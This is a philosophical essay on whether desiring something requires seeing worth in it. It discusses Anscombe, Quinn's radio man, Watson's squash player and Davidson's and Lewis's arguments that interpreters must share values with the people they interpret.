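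Gosling tests the claim about reasons on a more ordinary case. A man on holiday is looking round a small town for a restaurant because he wants breakfast. If asked what good breakfast is, he may agree that he enjoys it or that it keeps him going through the morning, but he had never thought about it and didn't set out for the sake of either. He has a reason to look for a restaurant, since he is working out how to get breakfast, but his reasons go back no further than a meal he always has. If "because it's breakfast" counts as saying what is desirable about something, then so will the same answer about lunch or tea, and Anscombe's requirement will exclude very little. Gosling finds it plausible that the man's reasoning is inferior, but has difficulty saying what is wrong with it.

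Another explanation of why the mud seems odd may be that hardly anybody wants a saucer of it, whereas we don't question someone who wants breakfast because nearly everybody does. We can separate familiarity from worth by looking at wants that are common but pointless. Most people understand a child who wants to pick at a scab, and they don't suppose that the child sees anything good in it. Familiarity seems to be enough to make this want understandable.

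### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn's "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993) describes a man in a "strange functional state". Whenever he sees a radio that is off, he tries to turn it on. He doesn't do this to hear music or news, or even noise. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that his behaviour isn't a reflex, since he will enter a room because he believes there are radios in it, and stay out if he believes someone has wired them up with explosives.

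We can set out the argument from this case to the guise of the good in six steps:

1. The man's state disposes him to turn on any radio that he sees is off, and there is nothing more to the state.
2. This state gives him no reason to turn on a radio, not even a weak one.
3. Therefore, a bare disposition to do something doesn't give a person a reason to do it.
4. A desire always gives a person some reason to do what would satisfy it.
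5. Therefore, the man has no desire to turn on radios, and a desire must be more than a disposition to act.
6. What he lacks is any sense that there is something good about turning them on.

The case is good evidence that a bare disposition provides no reason. A reason here is something that would make it sensible for the radio man to turn on the radio, given what he knows, rather than whatever causes him to do it. Smithies and Weiss argue that a person has a reason in this sense only if he could rationally conclude by reflection that he has it. The radio man could discover his disposition only by noticing what he does, as someone might discover that he hums. Even once he knew about it, he would have found nothing that counts in favor of turning on radios.

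We can conclude that he doesn't want to turn them on only if we also assume that every desire gives a reason. Smithies and Weiss accept this, but a well-known example of Gary Watson's casts doubt on it. A losing squash player feels an urge to smash his racket against his opponent. He may have to grip the racket with both hands to stop himself. Many people would say he has no reason at all to hit the man, yet it is hard to deny that he wants to.

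Even if the radio man has no desire, he may lack something other than a sense of worth. Smithies and Weiss think he lacks a feeling. If silent radios bothered him, and he felt drawn to the switch and relieved when the sound came on, we would readily say that he wanted to turn them on, even if he thought it idiotic. They leave open whether feeling attracted to something means representing it as valuable.

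Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, summarise an objection by Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, who deny that the case of the man who turns on radios supports the guise of the good. They argue that if we learned that he thinks turning on radios is a fine thing to do, we would understand him no better, because we would then wonder why he thinks so. They suggest that he lacks a connection between the urge and his wider dispositions as an agent, such as a disposition to make long-term plans. Lauria and Deonna reply that an action can be odd and still be justified. A woman who saw turning on radios as good would arguably be irrational not to do it, and a policy of turning on radios might puzzle us just as much as her view that it is good.

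Their reply is a good one about justification, but an interpreter needs more. To make sense of the radio man, she needs to know what kind of good he sees in turning on radios, not just that he sees it as good. This is why Anscombe wouldn't accept "It's a good thing to have" as an answer. Yao (2019) likewise argues in *The Undesirable & the Adesirable* that the guise of the good must limit what people can see in the things they desire. In her view, its purpose is to pick out the motives we understand well enough to react to the person with attitudes such as resentment or gratitude.

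If any state that motivates counts as a desire, the radio man wants to turn on radios, and an interpreter could find this out just by watching him go from one radio to the next, without supposing that he sees any good in it. But she also relies on his having more ordinary desires. Part of her evidence that he has beliefs about the radios, and isn't simply jerking towards them, is that he stays out of the room with the explosives. She understands why he stays out because she assumes he wants to live. The case therefore doesn't count against the worth claim.

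### Wanting and valuing

In "Free Agency" (1975), Watson distinguished wanting from valuing, and one of his examples is a squash player who wants to hurt his opponent. Watson took a person's values to be what that person would defend, in a cool and honest moment, as belonging to a good life. He held that the player sees no value in hurting his opponent, not even a little that his other values outweigh.

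This refutes the simplest version of the guise of the good, on which a person who wants something believes that it is good. Tenenbaum and Graham Oddie hold instead that what we want appears good to us. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two equal lines still looks longer after we have measured both. Similarly, hitting his opponent may look good to the squash player even though he firmly believes that it isn't.

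A related problem is that people sometimes do what they think is worse. Someone stays up drinking although he has concluded, after considering everything, that going to bed would be better. As Tenenbaum explains it, Davidson solved this by distinguishing two judgements. The man judges that, given all the considerations, going to bed is better. He also judges, without qualification, that staying up is better, and he acts on that second judgement. Failing to bring the two into line is irrational but possible, and even then he sees what he is doing as better.

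Oddie goes further than the worth claim requires, because he thinks desiring something is the same as its appearing good. Lauria and Deonna mention some difficulties for this view. Othello might be so depressed that he sees Desdemona's well-being as good but doesn't desire it. We can also think it would have been good if Mozart had lived longer, but we seem to wish for this rather than desire it. Michael Stocker's "Desiring the Bad" (1979), one of the most influential attacks on the guise of the good, likewise relies partly on depression and on accidie, a listlessness in which people know what is worth doing but can't rouse themselves to do it. These people see worth in something without wanting it, which the worth claim allows.

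Velleman (1992) objects in *The Guise of the Good* that a small child wants things long before it has any idea that something can be worth wanting, and that adults teach it this idea by disciplining the desires it already has. Tenenbaum replies that a thing can appear good to a child without the child's thinking "This is good". On his view, wanting a biscuit is itself a way of seeing it as good. Similarly, someone who believes that it is raining takes this to be true without having to think about truth.

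Velleman considers and rejects a reply of this kind. We can describe a desire's direction of fit as "regarding something as good", but that isn't a judgement that the thing has any value. Similarly, a shopping list specifies what is to go into the basket but contains no judgement that the items are worth buying.

Defenders of the view that we want only what appears good to us have to explain what it means for something to appear good to someone, beyond attracting them. If it means nothing more, the view is true only in Thomas Hobbes's sense, that people call whatever they desire "good", and an interpreter would learn nothing from it. If it means appearing pleasant or appearing to offer knowledge, the view is false, because people want many other things. Tenenbaum thinks there is a middle position, in which the idea of the good limits what we can sensibly aim at but isn't a theory of what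 is good.

The comparison with the illusion suggests that the extra element might be the possibility of error. Something that looks good may turn out not to be worth having, just as a line that looks longer may turn out not to be. Suppose a man has longed for years to live by the sea, but when he moves there he gets no satisfaction from it. He is disappointed even though he has exactly what he wanted, which makes sense if the life he imagined seemed good to him in a way that it turned out not to be. The radio man could never be disappointed like this, because once the radio is on, there is nothing more he expects of it. If this is what appearing good amounts to, the thesis isn't empty, but it doesn't fit everything that people want, since the guest who raps on the gong wasn't hoping for anything from it.

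### Whims, cravings, spite and despair

Whims are among the hardest cases for anyone who thinks that every desire presents its object as good. Anscombe avoids the problem by exempting them. A defender of the view can say that a guest who rapped on a gong on a whim thought it looked like fun. Sometimes this is true, but the guest's enjoying it doesn't show that it looked like fun to him beforehand. Gosling makes this point about someone who stands on tiptoe to see whether he can reach a spot on the wall. If stretching gives him a pleasant tingle that he didn't expect, the tingle can't be what attracted him to it. Döring and Eker also say that someone can want to go to the kitchen for a drink without having any positive view of doing so at the time.

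Defenders of the view that wanting something requires seeing worth in it are often right about cravings. An ex-smoker who thinks cigarettes are worthless may still find that the next one looks pleasant, and he would probably stop wanting it if he learned that it was a stage prop with no taste or nicotine. The view is harder to defend for an addict who no longer expects any pleasure from the drug. Defenders can say that he sees it as a source of relief, which is true if he is shaking and sweating. But if the craving is the only thing to be relieved, relief can't explain why he has the craving.

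A spiteful person may want a thing for its badness, which seems to be the opposite of seeing good in it. Augustine wrote that when he stole pears as a boy, he had "no motive for my wickedness except wickedness itself". Milton's Satan says, "Evil be thou my good". Anscombe answered by asking Satan what is good about its being evil. Satan could reply that he keeps his liberty by refusing to submit, and we understand that as something to care about. Velleman wants a moral psychology with room for agents who are "disaffected, refractory, silly, satanic, or punk", and he would say that Anscombe has made Satan too respectable.

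Defenders of the thesis who say that a spiteful person values his freedom need some evidence that he sees freedom in the act, since otherwise they could rescue the thesis in every case by saying the same thing. Milton provides evidence of what Satan values. In the first book of *Paradise Lost*, Satan considers that God may bring good out of the devils' evil, and resolves that they must then work to spoil that good. He wants evil as a way of opposing God, which is what matters to him. Augustine might similarly have lost interest in the pears if the owner had offered them to him. The squash player, by contrast, needn't think that his opponent deserves to be hurt or that hitting him would prove anything. We understand his urge because we know what losing is like.

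Someone in despair may also want to make his own life worse. The Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard described a "demonic" form of despair in which a man refuses all help because he wants his misery to be evidence against existence. *Demonic despair under the guise of the good* (Fremstedal 2019) discusses this case and sets Kierkegaard and Anscombe against Velleman. A defender of the view that wanting something requires seeing worth in it can say that such a man sees worth in being right about how badly the world has treated him. But other people in despair aren't trying to prove anything. A man might smash his plates one after another and say, truthfully as far as anyone can tell, that there is no point in this or in anything else.

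Kieran Setiya gives a general argument that a man who smashes plates because his wife has left him could be acting for a reason, even if he sees nothing good in smashing them. Everyone agrees that people act for bad reasons, so it can be true both that the man is smashing plates because his wife has left him and that her leaving is no reason to think smashing plates is good. Setiya sees no reason why the man couldn't believe both. Tenenbaum replies that two things can be true together without anyone being able to believe them together. The standard example is "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining". This may well be true of someone who hasn't looked out of the window, but he can't sensibly believe it himself.

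Tenenbaum's reply shows that Setiya's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises, but not that it is false. "I'm smashing these because she left, and that's no reason to smash anything" sounds much less absurd than the sentence about the rain. A defender would probably say that her leaving explains his mood but isn't a consideration he acts on. The Intelligibility Constraint, a principle stated in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, supports this. It requires anyone who acts for a reason to find what he is doing intelligible. If the man is as baffled by the broken plates as we are, he isn't acting for a reason, although he still wants to break them.

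### Which desires the claim covers

Exchanging examples like these will probably end in stalemate, as Oderberg (2015) expects in *All for the Good*. He instead defends the guise of the good by defining goodness as the fulfilment of a living thing's natural tendencies. The thesis follows almost at once from this definition, which a Humean has no reason to accept.

The examples of the guest with the gong, the child with the scab and the squash player still show that a person can want something without seeing any worth in it, unless "seeing worth" just means wanting. According to Tenenbaum, Raz himself came to restrict the thesis to normal cases.

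The claim that wanting something requires seeing worth in it is much more plausible for desires that explain what people do for a reason. When someone gives her reason for going to market, she says what she thought favored going, and if she thought nothing did, we would doubt that she had a reason. The man's desire for breakfast is a partial exception, because he has a reason for looking for a restaurant but wants breakfast itself out of habit.

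Alex Gregory thinks it would be strange if the thesis applied to our intentions and actions but not to our desires. He argues that if our beliefs about reasons limit what we intend, this is because they already limit the desires that our intentions come from. But people often have desires that they decline to act on. The squash player wants to hit his opponent and also wants to behave decently, but when he thinks about what to do, he finds something to say only in favour of behaving decently. So his thinking can limit what he does without having limited what he wanted.

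The worth claim is probably true as a description of people. Most adults could say what they see in the things they go to some trouble to get, though some might have to think about it first. But the claim is that an agent *must* see something worthwhile in most of what it wants, and none of these examples establishes that. The radio man has one pointless desire among many ordinary ones. To show that he couldn't have had hundreds of pointless desires and no others, we need an argument about an agent's desires taken together.

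## Davidson's argument that interpreter and agent must share values

Davidson gave an argument of this kind in "Expressing Evaluations" (1984), now a chapter of *Problems of Rationality*. The argument doesn't depend on every desire presenting its object as good, so it allows the woman from the bakery to have any number of whims. Its premises are about what it takes to work out another person's beliefs, desires and meanings together. Davidson concluded that creatures with thoughts, values and speech "necessarily share their leading values with us". He thought this followed from what we mean by belief and desire, and didn't just happen to be true of human beings.

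### The argument step by step

Davidson didn't number his premises, but we can set out the argument like this:

1. A person has beliefs, desires and meaningful words only if these form a largely coherent pattern.
2. Nothing is evidence about a person's beliefs, desires or meanings unless we make assumptions about the other two, so an interpreter has to work out all three together.
3. In the plainest cases, a belief or desire is about whatever causes it.
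4. An interpreter can identify that cause only as something she responds to as well, and she has to take the agent's response to be basically similar to her own.
5. She must therefore find that the agent agrees with her about most plain matters of fact and shares many of her basic values.
6. There is no other way of understanding anyone, and a creature that nobody could understand in this way has no thoughts or desires.
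7. Any creature with desires therefore shares many of its basic values with us.

Davidson's argument begins with the coherence claim, extended to beliefs and words. As in the bakery example, a desire explains an action only together with a belief. Davidson added that most desires also depend on beliefs for their content. For example, someone who wants to go to the opera probably expects to enjoy it or believes that a companion would like him to come.

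Davidson based the premises about causes on how an interpreter works out what a sentence about rain means. She notices the rain and assumes that it has led the speaker to believe what it has led her to believe. "As with belief, so with desire", Davidson continued. The interpreter must also match enough of the speaker's values with her own to "give point to our differences".

Davidson thought that if we understand people's words at all, we have already found a good deal of common ground with them. He considered it an illusion that we first learn what people mean and then discover whether we share their basic values. He wasn't advising interpreters to be generous about other people's motives, since they can do that only after they have largely understood those people.

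### What the shepherd wants

Suppose an interpreter is snowed in with a shepherd whose language she doesn't know. He accepts the sentence "Moru" whenever the stove is burning and "Tep" whenever there is bread on the table. On a cold evening, with the stove out and the table bare, he would rather have "Moru" true than "Tep". By morning the stove is burning but he hasn't eaten, and he would rather have "Tep" true.

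The interpreter can make sense of the agent quickly if she assumes that he shares her basic concerns. She supposes that he, like her, was cold in the evening and is hungry in the morning. "Moru" then probably means that it is warm in the hut, and "Tep" that there is something to eat. When he props the door open in a snowstorm, she guesses that the smoke is stinging his eyes as it is hers and that he wants to let it out, not that he has stopped caring about the cold.

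Now suppose she assumes nothing about what he cares about. A burning stove also uses up wood, throws shadows on the wall and keeps mice out of the corner behind it. "Moru" could be about any of these, and perhaps he most wants shadows when it is cold. "Tep" might mean that something is covering part of the table. Each guess about what he wants goes with a different guess about what he means, and his preferences so far fit every such pair.

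She can still narrow down what "Moru" means. He doesn't accept it when she carries half the woodpile outside, or when she lights a candle, which throws shadows. But he does accept it one bright afternoon when the sun has warmed the hut and nobody has lit the stove. After enough tests like these, she can be confident that "Moru" means "It is warm in here". She has assumed that he can tell whether a room is warm, but not that he likes it warm. Since she had already recorded that he wanted "Moru" to be true on a cold evening, she now knows that he wanted the hut to be warm. If he had wanted "Moru" to be false, she would have concluded from the same tests that he liked the cold.

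Davidson's own method, which starts from preferences between sentences, works the same way. It does not require the interpreter to like what the speaker likes.

Davidson could answer that the example is about one sentence, and that he never ruled out individual differences. But the example can be extended to her whole translation. Suppose that, according to it, the shepherd prefers cold to warmth, hunger to food, and a hut with mice to one without. If he lights the stove every evening and sets traps, he is constantly working against his own desires, and she should start again. Her reason is the mismatch between his desires and his actions, which is a failure of coherence. If he puts out the stove and feeds his bread to the mice, his actions fit the desires she attributes to him. She would check her translation very carefully, because hardly anyone is like that, but this doesn't show that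 nobody could be.

### Comparing how much two people want something

In his 1986 essay "The Interpersonal Comparison of Values", Davidson distinguished the pressure on an interpreter to find an agent's preferences consistent from the pressure to find that they agree with her own. He thought that preferences could perhaps depart further than beliefs from what we consider reasonable, and that we find disagreement about general principles harder to make sense of than disagreement about particular things. Other evidence can also outweigh the pressure towards agreement. If everything else the interpreter has learned shows that a sentence means "My brother is ill", she may have to accept that the agent believes this and is glad of it, although she would hate it to be true of her own brother.

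Davidson used these ideas to address a problem about the strength of desires. We can multiply all of a person's utilities by the same positive number, or add the same amount to each, without changing what the theory predicts that the person will choose:

$$U'(x)=a\,U(x)+b,\qquad a>0$$

We could assign the mountaineer's outcomes utilities of 100, 50 and 0 instead of 1, 0.5 and 0 and still predict the same choices. So we can't use these numbers to tell whether he wants his view more than someone else wants a loaf of bread. Yet we compare people's desires all the time, and Davidson remarked that we usually find this no harder than weighing our own conflicting interests.

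In Davidson's example, a woman is selling a house that two people want. They have similar incomes and responsibilities, but one is willing to pay more, and she concludes that he wants it more. If she treats this as a reason to sell to him, Davidson thought, she is already making a value judgement. Frederic Schick had proposed a rule for comparing people's desires: assign one number to everyone's most preferred outcome and another to everyone's least preferred outcome. Davidson took this to be a proposal about how to treat people fairly, not a discovery about how much they want things.

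The economist John Harsanyi thought such comparisons were factual. He argued that if two people behave alike in every relevant way, it is bad scientific method to suppose that one of them secretly gets more out of the same situation. Davidson objected that the comparison explains nothing. Suppose a strong man will work for lower wages than a weaker man with the same needs. Saying that he dislikes the work less does not explain this, because if we multiplied one man's utilities by ten, we would still predict the same choices at every wage. His choices are therefore no evidence for one comparison over another.

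Davidson's solution was that the seller has a basis for comparing the buyers before she tries to. She had to fit their desires to her own to work out what they wanted, so her central values provide a common standard that she never had to choose.

This may not be enough. Suppose she values a garden at 3, a spare room at 2 and a short walk to the station at 1, and finds that both buyers want these things in the same proportions. She could write the second buyer's utilities as 3, 2 and 1 or as 30, 20 and 10, and either set would have the same proportions as hers. To choose between these scales, she has to assume that a garden matters to him about as much as it does to her. She can then place his other desires, such as a wish to live near his mother, on the same scale. But this comparison relies on a strong version of the sharing claim, so it can't be evidence for that claim.

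### What causes a desire

Davidson's argument is weakest where it moves from belief to desire. Rain is present to cause the belief that it is raining, but what a person wants is often not yet present to cause the desire. A man lost in the desert wants water because his body is short of it, even if there is no water near him.

In *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, Ludwig (2020) explains that an interpreter can work out what a speaker's sentence about the full moon means because the speaker usually accepts it when, and only when, the moon is full. Desires don't usually match the world in this way, because their function is to get the world to match them. We find out what people want indirectly, by looking for desires that would make their behaviour rational given what they believe. Ludwig concludes that we may need to agree with someone's beliefs to identify what he wants, but we don't obviously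 need to share his values.

A defender of Davidson could point out that things often cause people to want them, as when a hungry woman sees a loaf in a bakery window. But the same loaf has no effect on her after lunch, whereas rain convinces her that it is raining whether or not she has eaten. An interpreter who looked for whatever was present each time she wanted bread might find an empty stomach more often than a loaf.

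Even when a desire is about the thing that caused it, knowing the cause doesn't tell us whether the person is for or against it. When a spider runs across a wall, one person may be delighted and another may want it gone. We can tell that both are responding to the spider without assuming that either feels as we do. Davidson told interpreters to treat the agent's response as basically similar to their own, but the fact that two people are responding to the same thing is no reason to expect their responses to be similar.

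Davidson also argued in the 1986 essay that we interpret other people using our own sentences, whose meaning depends on the part they play in our thoughts, feelings and behaviour. If we use one of these sentences to say what somebody else thinks, it must play a similar part in his life. This is convincing for some words. If we translated a shepherd's word as "painful" and then found that he disliked nothing he applied it to, we would suspect a mistranslation. But a farmer who longs for rain in a drought and a bride who dreads it mean the same thing by "rain". Davidson would need to show that words like "painful" are common enough in any language to guarantee that its speakers share many of our values.

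### Whether desires depend on one another

Another of Davidson's arguments for charity about beliefs relied on how beliefs depend on one another. Someone who thinks he sees a snake must have many true beliefs about snakes, such as that they have no legs. Otherwise, we would have no reason to say that he was thinking about a snake. A false belief therefore needs a background of true ones. If desires depended on one another in the same way, a strange desire might need a background of sensible ones.

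Davidson said that desires form a web of this kind, but as Ludwig points out, he gave examples only for beliefs. Ludwig suggests some for desires. A person whose desires flatly conflict has to rank one above the other. Her preferences should be transitive. If she wants something and knows what it requires, she should want that too, at least in that respect. These are all requirements of consistency, and someone could meet them while caring only about shadows and woodpiles. Similarly, Anscombe's man needs many true beliefs about mud before he can want a saucer of it, but he doesn't seem to need any other desires in particular.

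Paul Hurley (2020), in *Davidson's Debt to Anscombe*, reads Davidson as holding that wanting something consists partly in holding it desirable. A cook who wants to improve the taste of a stew holds that improving it would be desirable. If challenged, he can mention other things he holds desirable, such as his guests' enjoyment. If evidence convinced him that there was nothing desirable about improving the stew, he would stop wanting to do it. On this reading, desires support one another much as beliefs do, and an interpreter can apply charity to the judgements they contain.

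This would give Davidson much of what he needs, but it relies on the view that people judge everything they want to be desirable. But the squash player wants to hit his opponent even though he sees nothing good in it. Davidson himself described in 1963 a man who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint but never believes it would be worth doing. In *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Paul Hurley*, Myers (2020) takes this example to show that Davidson thought a person could desire something without judging it desirable, and says that he can't think of any place where Davidson later changed his mind.

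### Myers's defence

Robert Myers has defended Davidson's argument for many years. In *Finding Value in Davidson*, Myers (2004) asked whether Davidson could argue against scepticism about objective values the way he argued against scepticism about the external world. If charity must govern desires as it governs beliefs, it seems he could.

In *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument*, a 2016 book by Claudine Verheggen and Myers, Myers suggested a way round the problem of what causes a desire. He started from normative beliefs, or beliefs about what there is reason to do. Davidson's arguments for agreement about beliefs might apply directly to these. He then connected these beliefs to desires by claiming that a person's desires "aim, as a system, to get normative matters right". A single desire, such as the yen for paint, can get them wrong, but most of what a person wants depends on what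 she thinks she has reason to do.

A Humean would say that this is backwards, and that beliefs about reasons merely express desires. Myers replied with the example of a chess player who wants to beat good opponents because she thinks it worthwhile to develop the skills this takes. She could improve her chances by unnerving them, but she isn't at all inclined to, because winning that way wouldn't require those skills. If wanting to win were just a disposition to do whatever makes winning more likely, she would be at least slightly inclined to unnerve them.

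Ludwig answers that hardly any modern Humean holds such a simple view. In decision theory, desires have weights, and what a person intends depends on all of them together. To see how this works, suppose that winning is worth 2 to her and gaining skill is worth 10. If she plays fairly, she has a 50 per cent chance of winning and a 90 per cent chance of improving. If she unnerves her opponent, the chances are 80 per cent and 10 per cent. The expected values are then:

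$$\text{fair play: }0.5\times 2+0.9\times 10=10$$
$$\text{unnerving: }0.8\times 2+0.1\times 10=2.6$$

If she is rational, she will play fairly and won't form any intention to unnerve anyone.

Myers replied that a theory like this still gives her some reason to unnerve her opponent. In these figures, the better chance of winning adds 1.6 to the value of unnerving the opponent, but she may see no value in winning that way. A Humean can say that she wants to win only as a way of gaining skill, so winning should have no weight of its own. Myers then asked whether she must see some value in every way of gaining the skill. If not, the Humean has to appeal to a further desire, and Myers didn't think such appeals could go on forever.

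His objection is persuasive about winning at chess, but less so about the desires where a Humean would stop. It isn't obviously wrong to say that anything that would relieve a person's severe pain has some appeal for her, even if she would never do it. Myers also saw a danger of arguing in a circle, because part of the attraction of his account of desire is that it allows Davidson's argument to succeed. He hoped to make the circle "as broad and as welcoming as possible" by showing that the whole package leads to attractive views in ethics, but this won't persuade anyone who doubts the package.

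Even if Myers is right that desires follow the agent's own beliefs about reasons, those beliefs could be completely different from the interpreter's. To show that interpreter and agent must share values, he also needs an argument that their beliefs about reasons must largely agree.

### Two people and a blackberry bush

Davidson introduced triangulation to explain what makes a thought about one thing rather than another. When a woman watches television, a long chain of causes leads to her thought, including events in a studio, a signal in a cable, the picture on the screen and the light reaching her eyes. He thought that if we look at her alone, we can't find anything that makes her thought about the screen rather than the signal or the light. But if a friend is watching too, and each of them responds to the screen and to the other's responses, we can say that they are thinking about the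 screen, because that is where the two chains of causes meet.

Verheggen acknowledges that the causal chains meet in more than one place, since the light in front of the screen and the signal in the cable affect both people. She thinks the two can settle what they are thinking about only if they speak to each other and understand that they might be mistaken. Suppose two people who have been picking blackberries come to a bush with none on it. One says it is the bush they picked last week, and the other says they have taken a wrong turn. They have to settle this between them, so neither can treat whatever seems right to her as right. Verheggen argues that someone who had always been alone would have no such check.

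Ludwig doubts that a companion makes this difference. He imagines Robin, an exact physical copy of one of us who forms by chance on a desert island. She finds an empty blackberry bush and makes noises that sound just like an English speaker complaining that the berries have gone. Either her behaviour settles what she thinks, and she doesn't need a companion, or some wildly different interpretation fits it equally well. In the second case, a similar interpretation should fit Friday, a copy of her best friend elsewhere on the island. Ludwig expects the wild interpretations to fit together as well as the sensible ones do when the two meet and argue about bushes.

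A defender of Davidson can reply that Ludwig describes Robin's situation on the island from the outside, while the argument concerns whether Robin herself could understand the difference between seeming right and being right. But Ludwig notes that wrong decisions have consequences. If Robin goes back to the wrong bush, she will be hungry, and it is hard to see why this couldn't teach her that she had made a mistake.

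Ludwig allows that Davidson could concede all this and keep nearly everything else he wanted by requiring only that a thinker be capable of communicating with others, not that she have done so. The more serious difficulty for shared values is that triangulation may not work for normative beliefs at all. Ingvald Fergestad (2026), in *Triangulation and Ethics*, notes that triangulation's main purpose is epistemological and asks whether it is wide enough to cover ethics.

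Two people can triangulate on a bush because it affects both of them. To triangulate on what there is reason to do, they would need something normative that affects both of them. Myers accepts this and thinks that normative properties must themselves be causes. He cites Davidson's description of the evaluative properties of things as "attitude-causing". People might also settle their values by tacit bargaining, as the philosopher Gilbert Harman suggested, but this wouldn't be triangulation because they wouldn't be trying to get anything right.

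Ludwig gives a simpler account of how people come to think that it is wrong to stick pins in others. They respond to the pinpricks and the harm these cause, and conclude that the act is wrong because they have a principle against causing harm for no good reason. People with a different principle could reach a different verdict from the same facts. We might still translate one of their words as "wrong" if it played the same part in guiding their actions.

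In another of Ludwig's examples, a group of sociopaths settle on an island and raise children who are sociopaths too. After several generations, their descendants have lost most of our moral vocabulary. Ludwig thinks visitors could interpret them easily, even though the two groups would share only the norms of prudence and of forming beliefs sensibly. This is a good reason to doubt the moral claim. It is a weaker objection to the sharing claim, because the islanders presumably care about food, comfort and not being hurt, which visitors would recognise as things they value too. Ludwig's point about principles is a stronger objection to Davidson because it applies to values of every kind.

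In his published reply, Myers refers readers to the book for his answer to cases like the island, and argues mainly about what Davidson believed. He says that Davidson must have thought there were normative properties to triangulate on, because he applied triangulation to values. Myers makes a reasonable case for this, but it doesn't show that such properties exist. Paul Hurley thinks Davidson could do without them. On his view, the cook who judges that it would be desirable to improve the stew is already taking account of a world he shares with other people and the reasons they have to change it. Myers objects that this leaves out the causes that triangulation depends on.

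### How much agreement interpretation needs

Davidson's premises about coherence, and about working out beliefs, desires and meanings together, support only the coherence claim. His premise about causes adds that the interpreter and the agent must agree about many plain facts. The interpreter in the hut relied on such agreement to find out what "Moru" meant. The claim that the interpreter and the agent must share values depends on the instruction to treat the agent's desires as similar responses to the same things, and neither the example of rain nor triangulation justifies applying that instruction to values in general.

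Davidson's argument has a further gap because he counted plain wanting as an evaluative attitude. If the argument worked, it would directly show only that the interpreter and the agent want many of the same things. To conclude that they share values, we would also need the worth claim.

Davidson has a better case for a weaker claim. To translate words like "painful", an interpreter probably has to find that the speaker dislikes some of the things she dislikes. When her evidence fits several interpretations equally well, she will usually do better to choose the one that gives the speaker familiar concerns, but these needn't be her own. If she had lived among the shepherd's people for years and knew that they cared a great deal about shadows, she would be right to consider shadows first, even if she had never cared about them herself.

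## Whether values belong to the desire or only to the method of attributing it

When two translations fit the shepherd's behaviour equally well, an interpreter should choose the one that gives him familiar concerns. A Humean can accept this as advice about how to find out what the shepherd wants and still hold that his wanting involves no values. To answer the Humean, a follower of Davidson needs interpretationism, the view that the best interpretation determines what the shepherd wants. If that view is right, and assumptions about value help determine which interpretation is best, those assumptions also help determine what he wants.

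### An ideal interpreter

Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, examines a version of this view that he finds in Davidson and in the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this version, a person believes something if and only if an ideal interpreter would judge that he does. The interpreter is a human being with perfect concentration and all the relevant evidence, except that nobody tells her what the subject believes or wants. We are supposed to be able to know that this equivalence holds without investigating anyone. The view covers desires too, though Byrne concentrates on beliefs. He compares it to the idea that something is morally good if and only if an ideally impartial observer would judge it good.

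Even if this were true, it wouldn't tell us what a belief is. The interpreter's judgement is a belief, so the account uses belief to explain belief. Byrne adds that an "if and only if" claim gives us no reason to treat either side as more basic. So an interpreter's judgements about desires could perfectly match what people want even if values belonged only to her method of attributing desires.

He also argues that the match isn't perfect. A man walking through a forest sees a rabbit in the grass, thinks "Lo, a rabbit", shows no sign of having seen it and soon forgets it. He believed that there was a rabbit there, but even somebody who had watched his every movement couldn't have known. The same can happen with a desire. A woman passing a bakery may want a bun for a moment, walk on and never think of it again. To discover this, the interpreter would have to know what she would have done if,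 say, a friend had offered to buy her one. Byrne replies that an interpreter with a vast stock of such knowledge no longer resembles an anthropologist or anyone else who actually interprets people, so we lose whatever reason we had to trust the comparison.

Byrne also finds no good argument that an interpreter can always learn a speaker's language by observing him, as Davidson's view requires, especially when the speaker hardly talks. And an interpreter who uses everyday methods might fail with a man who gives off rays that confuse anyone near him. Byrne then considers a weaker view, on which the interpreter may miss some beliefs but is always right about the ones she attributes. This view fails too, because a man who reaches for a cup when the tea is ready may seem to believe that there is a cup on the table when he actually suspects an illusion and is playing along.

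These objections are convincing against any view that ties what people want to what an observer could work out, but they don't affect a theory that keeps the idea of a best interpretation without the observer.

### Lewis's Karl

David Lewis held a theory of this kind. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he would behave in other circumstances, and asks what these facts imply about his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis sometimes speaks of a "mighty knower" who works out the answer, but only to make the problem vivid. His question is "how do the facts determine these facts?", so Byrne's criticism isn't aimed at him. The forgotten bun causes no difficulty, because what the woman would have done is among the facts Lewis starts from.

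He proposed six principles that a correct interpretation must satisfy as well as possible:

- *Charity.* Karl believes what he ought to believe and desires what he ought to desire, with allowances for the life he has led.
- *Rationalization.* Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Of the things he could do, he does the one with the highest expected utility.
- *Truthfulness.* Karl and the people he talks to have a convention of speaking the truth. For example, he wants not to shout the word for "lion" unless there is a lion.
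- *Generativity.* The meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules.
- *Manifestation.* The sentences he is disposed to utter normally express what he believes.
- *Triangle.* His beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Lewis preferred to apply Charity and Rationalization before working out what Karl's words mean. The interpreter therefore makes assumptions about what is worth wanting before translating any of Karl's sentences.

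Charity doesn't require Karl to want the same things as we do. He may pour away good milk because he believes that it is poisoned, and with his belief we would do the same. Lewis's improved version of the principle requires only that a single system of basic intrinsic values, V, would produce roughly his desires from his beliefs and roughly our desires from ours:

$$D_{\text{Karl}}\approx V(B_{\text{Karl}}),\qquad D_{\text{us}}\approx V(B_{\text{us}})$$

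Here B stands for a system of beliefs and D for a system of desires. The match is only approximate because upbringing can change what people want for its own sake. For example, Karl may have learned to like raw eel.

These principles could constrain what desires are, and not only how we attribute them, because Lewis thought that they summarise what everyone already takes for granted about people, and that these platitudes define the words "belief", "desire" and "meaning". On his view, nothing counts as a system of desires unless it more or less satisfies them. If he is right, Charity is part of what we mean by "desire". The obvious reply for a Humean is to dispute which principles belong on the list. It's hard to see how a state could be a desire if it had nothing to do with the reasons for a person's behaviour, but much easier to doubt that it must come from basic values like ours.

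Adrian Piper objects in *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation* that Lewis isn't entitled to V. If we explain action by beliefs and desires alone, she argues, then things have value only because individuals happen to desire them. Many people desire food and shelter, but this is a statistical fact and gives neither of them intrinsic value. Lewis could reply that he uses "intrinsic values" to mean only what Karl wants for its own sake. This reply seems right, but then his theory would show only that Karl shares our basic desires. We would still need the worth claim to show that he shares our values.

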